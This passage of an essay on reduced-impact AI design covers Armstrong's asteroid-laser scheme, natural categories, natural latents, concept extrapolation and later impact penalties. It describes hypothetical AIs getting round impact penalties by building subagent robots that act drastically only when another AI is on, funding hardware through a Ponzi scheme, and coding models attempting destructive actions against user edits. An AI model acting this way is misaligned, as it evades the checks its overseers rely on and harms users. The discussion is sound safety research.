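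If an AI believes the vice-president is harmless, its L is zero. When it learns that the vice-president is a warmonger, the odds of war given X become 9 to 1, while the odds given ¬X stay at 1 to 99. The odds ratio is 891, so L rises to about 6.8. If the AI initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the vice-president is a warmonger and expects to find out, the variance is about 4.2. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the variance is 11.5, worse than the 9.7 for "currently grue" in the example with stones and clocks.

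The definition of nuclear war does not involve X, and the AI has only learned that one event would cause another. But this discovery changes the probability of Z given only one of X and ¬X. News of heavy rain affects the probability of "a flood if X, and a good harvest if ¬X" in the same way, so the formula does not distinguish the two cases.

On this evidence, "nuclear war" scores no better than N, the artificial category "nuclear war if X, and peace if ¬X". For "nuclear war", L is the log odds of war given X minus the log odds of war given ¬X. For N, L is their sum. News about the vice-president changes only the log odds given X, so L has the same variance for both categories. "Nuclear war" gains an advantage only from evidence that moves both log odds in the same direction, such as a report that a foreign power is preparing its missiles. An AI that expects plenty of such evidence would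 still rank the two categories correctly, but it could not treat a high score as proof that somebody had built X into a category.

One possible fix is to separate learning how the world works from learning what is happening in it. The AI could calculate the variance assuming the vice-president is a warmonger, calculate it again assuming he is harmless, and average the two. L is constant in each case, so the average variance is zero.

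But the same repair can rescue "currently grue". If the AI is 99 per cent sure that a stone is green and treats that belief as part of how the world works, only the clock can give it further evidence, and clocks leave L unchanged. To use the repair, designers would have to explain why a politician's temperament counts as a link between a death and a war, but a stone's colour doesn't count as one between the time of day and being grue. A causal diagram might explain this if its nodes were sensible. But Armstrong had turned to natural categories because N is as valid a node as "nuclear war" under the formal rules for such diagrams.

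A related case came up in the comments on *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. In that post, X means that a second AI, which sets the laser's other coordinate, is switched on. A reader pointed out that unless the second AI was on, the asteroid's destruction by a laser is not evidence that the first AI chose the right coordinate. Armstrong agreed that "the asteroid is destroyed by a laser" could therefore not serve as a natural category, and suggested that the AI would use "the asteroid hits the Earth" instead. "Destroyed by a laser" is as ordinary a description as "nuclear war", but it fails because it is physically connected to X.

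### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a later theory of natural concepts that does not use X. They consider two Bayesian reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden quantities, or "latents". They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

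In their answer, a latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions. "Mediation" means that the two parts of the world are independent once we know the latent, so the latent explains everything they have in common. "Redundancy" means that either part alone is enough to determine the latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately satisfies both. We can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about one chunk by examining a distant one.

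The main theorem is that a mediating latent always determines a redundant one. A redundant latent can be read from each part separately, so it contains only information the parts share, and all of that information passes through the mediator. So if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent that Bob might use. The converse also holds if Alice's latent mediates. Bob can use the whole of either part of the world as his latent, because once we know one part completely, we can learn nothing more from it about the other. If Alice's latent must be a function of his in both cases, each part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

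The theorems tolerate small errors in both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's true bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

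Approximation is essential here, as it was for Armstrong. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a post of June 2026, considers two copies of a random bit. If the copies are perfect, the bit is an exact natural latent. If noise replaces one copy with a fresh random bit 1 per cent of the time, the copies still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative quantity can be read with certainty from each copy alone. Armstrong's strange notes rule out a perfect score in much the same way. He had no principled limit on how far from perfect a category may be. For variables with a joint normal distribution, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (July 2026) derives an exact formula for the best trade-off any concept can achieve between the two errors. Even when two views are nearly identical, a concept that explains everything they have in common contains almost half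 a bit of information that one view alone cannot supply.

The theory also has a counterpart to the problem of the vice-president. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post of June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is nearly certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is nearly certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2^50. The natural latent is the whole million-bit message for Alice and empty for Bob, yet about 50 bits of evidence would bring either of them to the other's view. One reader asked whether this was a fault, since a single short paper can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the activity of the brain. If so, a concept may be good even though a small discovery changes its standing, and the same defence could be made for "nuclear war".

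Wentworth and Lorell have not removed the difficulty. In the post that accompanies their paper, also called *Natural Latents*, they acknowledge that the guarantee can fail when Alice's and Bob's predictions agree only approximately. In the same post, they withdrew a proof that a latent with some randomness can always be replaced by one without, after finding a fatal flaw in the proof.

Armstrong starts with a category and a known X, and examines how the AI's beliefs about both would change with new evidence. Wentworth and Lorell start with a fixed set of predictions and a division of the world into parts, and look for concepts that another mind could translate. The two approaches sometimes reach the same verdict, as with green and grue. If Alice sees two patches of a green stone by lamplight, she can tell from either patch that the stone is green, but she can't tell from either whether it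 is currently grue.

If each patch comes with a clock beside it, the natural latent becomes the stone's colour together with the time. But "currently grue or not" together with the time carries the same information, and natural latents are unique only up to such a translation. "Green" still does better on Armstrong's test if the AI also expects separate evidence about colours and times. This matters for his problem because he chose the president's death for being undeniably public. If every city's newspapers report both the death and whether there is a war, a reader in any city can work out whether N is true as easily as whether there is a war, so redundancy gives no reason to prefer "nuclear war" to N.

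## The asteroid design and what became of the idea

Armstrong proposed the two-AI laser in April 2015, two months before he posed the problem of the president. Armstrong and Levinstein call the two AIs Alice and Bob.

### Two AIs and one laser

A laser can deflect the asteroid if it receives the correct x- and y-coordinates. One AI, Alice, supplies x, and another, Bob, supplies y. Each is designed to give the correct coordinate and have a low impact, but its goals cover only worlds where the other AI is off. If Alice is off, the laser will miss because it lacks a correct x, so Bob can output the correct y without changing much. The same holds for Alice and x. Both are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid. The impact penalty still rules out escaping and taking over the world, because that would have a large impact even if the other AI were off.

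The design does not require either AI to hold a false belief. Bob may be 99.9999 per cent sure that Alice is on, but it is indifferent between all outcomes in that case, so its choice depends only on the one-in-a-million chance that Alice is off.

One reader pointed out that a plan can have a low impact in a doomed world and a high impact in a saved one. An AI might buy computing hardware with money from a Ponzi scheme, marketed only to people who would not want their money back before the asteroid struck. If the laser then destroys the asteroid, the debts fall due. Another reader asked why anyone would use two coordinates if designers can already make an AI act on a false assumption. Armstrong answered that "deflect the asteroid without undue impact on the world" is hard to define. Low impact seemed easier to define, and a false assumption much easier, so he hoped to combine those two to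 achieve the first.

He soon found a worse flaw. Instead of outputting a number, Bob could build a robot that aims the laser correctly if Alice is off and does something else, perhaps terrible, if Alice is on. Bob's penalty covers only the worlds in which Alice is off, where this robot is harmless. Even a robot not built to behave this way could go wrong if it can walk around and see that Alice is active. It would then face the same conflict as the AI that had to believe the president was dead, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect its behaviour to become just as unpredictable.

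Armstrong's first remedy was a test in which an imagined superintelligence reads Bob's output, knowing that Bob is relying on some assumption but not which one. If it could work out from the robot's code that Alice's status mattered, the code would fail. He thought this had potential but was still flawed, and by July he had replaced it with a restriction on the robot's values.

### The swing limit

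In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, X means that Alice is on, and Bob's good behaviour is known only given ¬X. Bob must now write the values of a robot that will move around, encounter things and finally aim the laser. Bob must define those values using categories that pass Armstrong's test for naturalness.

Armstrong saw that naturalness would be enough only for a perfectly nice AI, one that behaves well under every combination of circumstances. A real AI would be nice in expectation and might fail in rare cases. Those cases could be rare only because Alice is off. He therefore added a limit on "swing". For every combination of values that the categories Z₁, Z₂ and so on can take, the ratio

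P(Z₁ = a₁, Z₂ = a₂, … | X) / P(Z₁ = a₁, Z₂ = a₂, … | ¬X)

must lie between 1/100 and 100. If the combinations in which the robot misbehaves have a total probability of one in a million when Alice is off, they can have a probability of at most one in 10,000 when Alice is on.

The limit applies to the categories jointly, which makes it stricter than it looks. Seven independent facts that each become twice as likely given X exceed it, since 2 to the power of 7 is 128. But the consequences of a single event don't increase the ratio further. If Alice affects the fate of a city only by affecting whether the asteroid hits, the probability of the city's ruin given a hit is the same on both sides of the ratio and cancels out.

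A designer, or Bob, could still get round the limit by merging an event that depends heavily on X with one that does not. Take the category "it is raining or Alice's robot is in view". Suppose rain has a probability of 0.5, and Alice's robot is in view with a probability of 0.9 if Alice is on and one in a million if not. Turning Alice on raises the probability of the merged category from 0.5 to 0.95 and lowers that of its opposite from 0.5 to 0.05, so both ratios are acceptable. But the probability that the robot is in view changes by a factor of 900,000. Armstrong therefore also required that no category be divisible into natural parts whose probabilities change by a larger factor than that of the whole.

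These rules are supposed to make Bob's robot ignore its counterpart. It will almost certainly see Alice's robot wandering around, which could hardly happen if Alice were off. An event with so large a swing cannot appear in the robot's values, even as part of a larger category, so seeing it should give the robot no reason to change its behaviour. The fate of the Earth swings much less. Armstrong supposes that a correctly aimed laser cuts the chance of a hit by a factor of about ten, and that the asteroid was not certain to hit in the first place. Both assumptions matter:

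| Asteroid | Event | Probability if Alice is off | Probability if Alice is on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might miss anyway | Hit | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Might miss anyway | Miss | 0.1 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| Almost certain to hit | Hit | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Almost certain to hit | Miss | 0.001 | 0.9 | 900 |

The asteroid that is almost certain to hit fails the test because the laser makes a miss 900 times more likely. To pass with a laser that cuts the risk tenfold, an asteroid must have at least a 0.9 per cent chance of missing on its own. The test also limits how effective the laser can be. If the chance of a hit starts at 0.9, the laser can't reduce it below 0.009. These limits make the design least useful against the asteroids that most need deflecting.

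### What the readers found

Armstrong described two ways the design could fail safely. Bob might be unable to build a low-impact robot under these restrictions, in which case Bob would do nothing. Or Bob might find a way around the attempt to increase its impact, and would then be an ordinary low-impact AI that achieves little. Only a failure of the rules against merged categories would be dangerous.

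A commenter found a contradiction in the post. Armstrong had written that, with Alice off, Bob's desire for low impact would be strong enough that it would not want the correct y-coordinate output, but elsewhere he described Bob's robot aiming correctly with Alice off. Armstrong agreed and deleted the first statement. He had meant that Bob would not want the correct y-coordinate if the correct x-coordinate were there too.

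The correction does not resolve a difficulty that the same commenter had raised. The robot has to use one decision process whether Alice is on or off, so it cannot treat aiming as harmless by assuming that Alice is off. Suppose its low-impact values mention whether the asteroid hits the Earth. Once it has seen Alice's robot, it can predict that a correct y will probably save the planet, and a strong enough preference for low impact would make it miss on purpose. Armstrong accepted that the two aims conflict when Alice is on, but relied on the change being small enough to fall within the permitted swing. However, the swing limit determines which categories may appear in the robot's values, not how heavily the robot should weigh a tenfold change in one of them.

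Another reader raised the subagent problem again, one level down. Bob's robot could have the goal of building another robot with source code S, where S is a program that does drastic things only if Alice is on. The goal looks natural because whether Bob's robot has built the other one does not depend on X. Armstrong replied that the test would detect this. Suppose S is the code of a superintelligence that starts a nuclear war only given X. If Alice is on, a later war is evidence that Bob's robot built the superintelligence, but not if Alice is off. The reader answered with the point about the asteroid's destruction that made Armstrong give up "destroyed by a laser" as a category.

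That left the swing limit as the main safeguard. On Armstrong's account, the rules would ban the goal of building S only if S changed the probability of nuclear war by a large enough factor. (He wrote that the goal would be banned if the swing were less than 100, evidently meaning more.) The objection was that a hundredfold increase in the risk of something like nuclear war is not safe. If the risk would otherwise be 0.1 per cent, the limit allows it to rise to 10 per cent.

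Armstrong responded by reducing the permitted swing to 2. Since the deflection would break that limit, he made an exception for it. Let A be the event that, a week later, someone announces that the asteroid missed. The categories must now satisfy the limit when worlds with A and X are compared to worlds with A and ¬X. A world in which the two AIs saved the Earth must therefore resemble one in which the asteroid missed by luck. In the example above, the permitted risk of nuclear war falls to 0.2 per cent.

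Armstrong and Levinstein use the same device to get stock market advice from a single low-impact AI. Its owners promise to announce that the advice was good if they have grown ten times richer within a year, and the penalty compares only worlds in which they make the announcement. The owners must have some chance of getting rich without the AI, perhaps by picking one of a thousand stocks at random. The AI then works as what Armstrong and Levinstein call a "probability pump", which makes an outcome that could have happened anyway more likely. Telling an AI to bring about the announcement would be very dangerous, since it could do so without making anyone rich. In this design the announcement is used only to select which worlds to compare, and in a world without the AI it is a fair sign that the owners got rich.

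However, the exception has a gap, because Armstrong's formula limits swing only in worlds where the announcement comes. If the laser leaves a 9 per cent chance of a hit, the formula does not limit what the robots do in the worlds where the asteroid hits. He could add a matching condition for them, but the exchange did not get that far. One remark there was that "this might be the fatal flaw". Armstrong himself was not sure the idea was sound, "at least not yet", and he later added a note that the post was unclear and he would need to redo it.

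### An open problem in the paper

Armstrong and Levinstein did not adopt the July design as a solution. They suggest that an AI might derive general concepts of low impact, such as not filling the universe with self-replicating probes, while assuming that the other AI is off. A subagent might then apply these concepts when the other AI is on. The subagent must not conclude that low impact includes aiming badly. Armstrong and Levinstein think designers could prevent this conclusion by using categories roughly independent of X, or by conditioning on an announcement. They have no comparable answer to artificial concepts that permit a nuclear war if X. They call research on the problem ongoing and cite four of Armstrong's posts, including the one on asteroids.

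The basic penalty needs a very large number of varied facts, but it does not need natural categories, because the AI need not understand the facts as people do. For example, the designers can define the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise, but the signal would still help distinguish some worlds from others. If a few of the billions of facts are as contrived as grue, the rest still constrain the AI. Designers need natural categories only when they want low impact learned under one condition to carry over to another.

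### Whether impact can be value-free

Armstrong later came to doubt that anyone can define low impact without human values. He argued that a powerful AI cannot avoid affecting the world, so it has to trade some effects against others. It might find, for example, that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably alter the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being is trivial by comparison, but nobody would want the AI to do that to correct the orbits. People are indifferent to some enormous physical changes and care intensely about some tiny ones, so human values determine which impacts are large or dangerous.

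One commenter replied that people do care about chaotic changes in the weather, but leave them to luck because they can't control them. If people could steer a hurricane away from a city, they would care a great deal. This makes a low-impact AI harder to design, since it might foresee effects that people ignore only because they can't foresee them.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a safe system must contain some information about human values but called this a very weak conclusion. GPT-3 already contained a great deal of this information. He saw no reason why designers would have to build in all human values, when an AI could instead do what a well-motivated human assistant would do. Armstrong asked what such an AI should do if its actions would decide which of two new AI designs people deploy, when either would put the world in an unprecedented situation. Shah answered that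 the AI should explain the options to the human and ask. In a related exchange, Armstrong said that an AI able to judge which trade-offs are acceptable would know so much about human preferences that little would remain to be done.

The disagreement is about how much the AI must know about what people want. Shah's assistant needs to know when to ask, which seems to require much less than knowing what a person would want in every possible future. But this approach loses the original appeal of reduced impact, which was that designers could compute it as a number without consulting anybody.

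Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has designed impact measures of her own, took a middle position in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. She thought it probably impossible to build a measure that is both useful and independent of values, and credited the point to Shah. In an example of Armstrong's, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if someone cared about that particular water. Krakovna thought a measure could still be worth having if it depended on values. Designers can put human preferences into the description of the world that the measure uses, or into the weights it gives to different outcomes. A separate term for impact might also make an AI's goals easier for people to understand. She considered the paper on Alice and Bob important mainly because she thought it had introduced the comparison with a world in which the AI does nothing.

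### Concept extrapolation

By 2022 Armstrong had left the Future of Humanity Institute for the company Aligned AI, where he worked on a broader version of the problem. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses "model splintering" to describe how the concepts behind an AI's goals can break down in new circumstances. "Concept extrapolation" means extending them to those circumstances. In his example, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people captioned "happy" and unsmiling people captioned "sad". It then gains the ability to change the captions. Until then, nothing had forced it to distinguish a happy face from the word "happy".

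His account of which concepts should be distinguished resembles his account of green and grue. For example, a set of pictures might show one digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit could also be used to sort the pictures. If the AI then meets unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, the useful division is between top and bottom. If it meets digits whose left and right halves don't match, another division becomes useful. The unlabelled pictures help determine which division is useful, much as the expected evidence determined whether a category was natural in his 2015 account.

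Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They start with labelled examples in which two concepts always agree, and unlabelled examples in which they sometimes don't. Several classifiers learn to fit all the labels. The method then finds the unlabelled examples on which the classifiers already disagree most, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those. It doesn't train them to disagree on the rest, because the researchers want "naturally" diverse hypotheses that do not disagree "artificially" where the concepts still agree. The researchers also assume that human concepts have boundaries in sparsely populated regions of the data, and cite Wentworth's work on natural abstractions in support.

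The user has to supply a minimum rate of disagreement. In tests on six sets of images and text, a version that assumed 10 per cent beat the other methods when the true rate was 10 per cent, but did worse as the true rate rose. A version that assumed 50 per cent did best when the true rate was 50 per cent or higher, and poorly when it was lower. An earlier paper, *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), reports that an agent built on the same approach solved a standard video-game test of whether an AI pursues the intended goal in new surroundings.

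This is real progress on a simpler problem than the one about the president. The method produces a set of candidate concepts, and a person can pick the right one using a few labelled examples from the new circumstances. Armstrong's programmers had no such examples and had to extend the concept of niceness to a world where nobody could yet tell the AI what was nice.

### Impact penalties for current agents

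Researchers have kept the idea of an impact penalty but not the asteroid design. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes low impact one of five separate parts of an AI's goal. It ranks below deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, but above the task. The penalty is the average change that an action makes to the expected values of a set of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. If there are four such goals and an action cuts the expected value of one from 0.9 to 0.1 without affecting the others, the penalty is 0.2. Nayebi proves that, under stated assumptions, an AI with this combination of goals will wait for human approval and leave the off switch alone. The proofs do not depend on any particular choice of auxiliary goals, but a designer has to choose some, which is one way human values can enter the design.

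Designers of language-model agents usually penalise harms that they can name. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. Penalising that harm cut its rate among favours designed as traps from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so part of the gain came from helping less. This is a mild form of the problem with the asteroid design. Agents given automatic feedback on errors that their earlier edits had caused seemed to keep granting favours but choose safer ways to do so.

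OpenAI took an even narrower approach after finding that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. According to *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company trained that model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting changes, and rewarded the model for not undoing them.

An agent taught to avoid named harms may still fail to extend what it learned to new cases. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports on adapters, small trained add-ons that teach a language model to ask for confirmation before it uses a tool with risky effects. An adapter that never saw descriptions of those effects tied the habit to the tools' names and lost much of it with new tools. Each tool's name and effects had always gone together in training, so the agent's good behaviour did not show which of them it had learned to respond to. One of the researchers'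 remedies was to include the effects in every tool's description.
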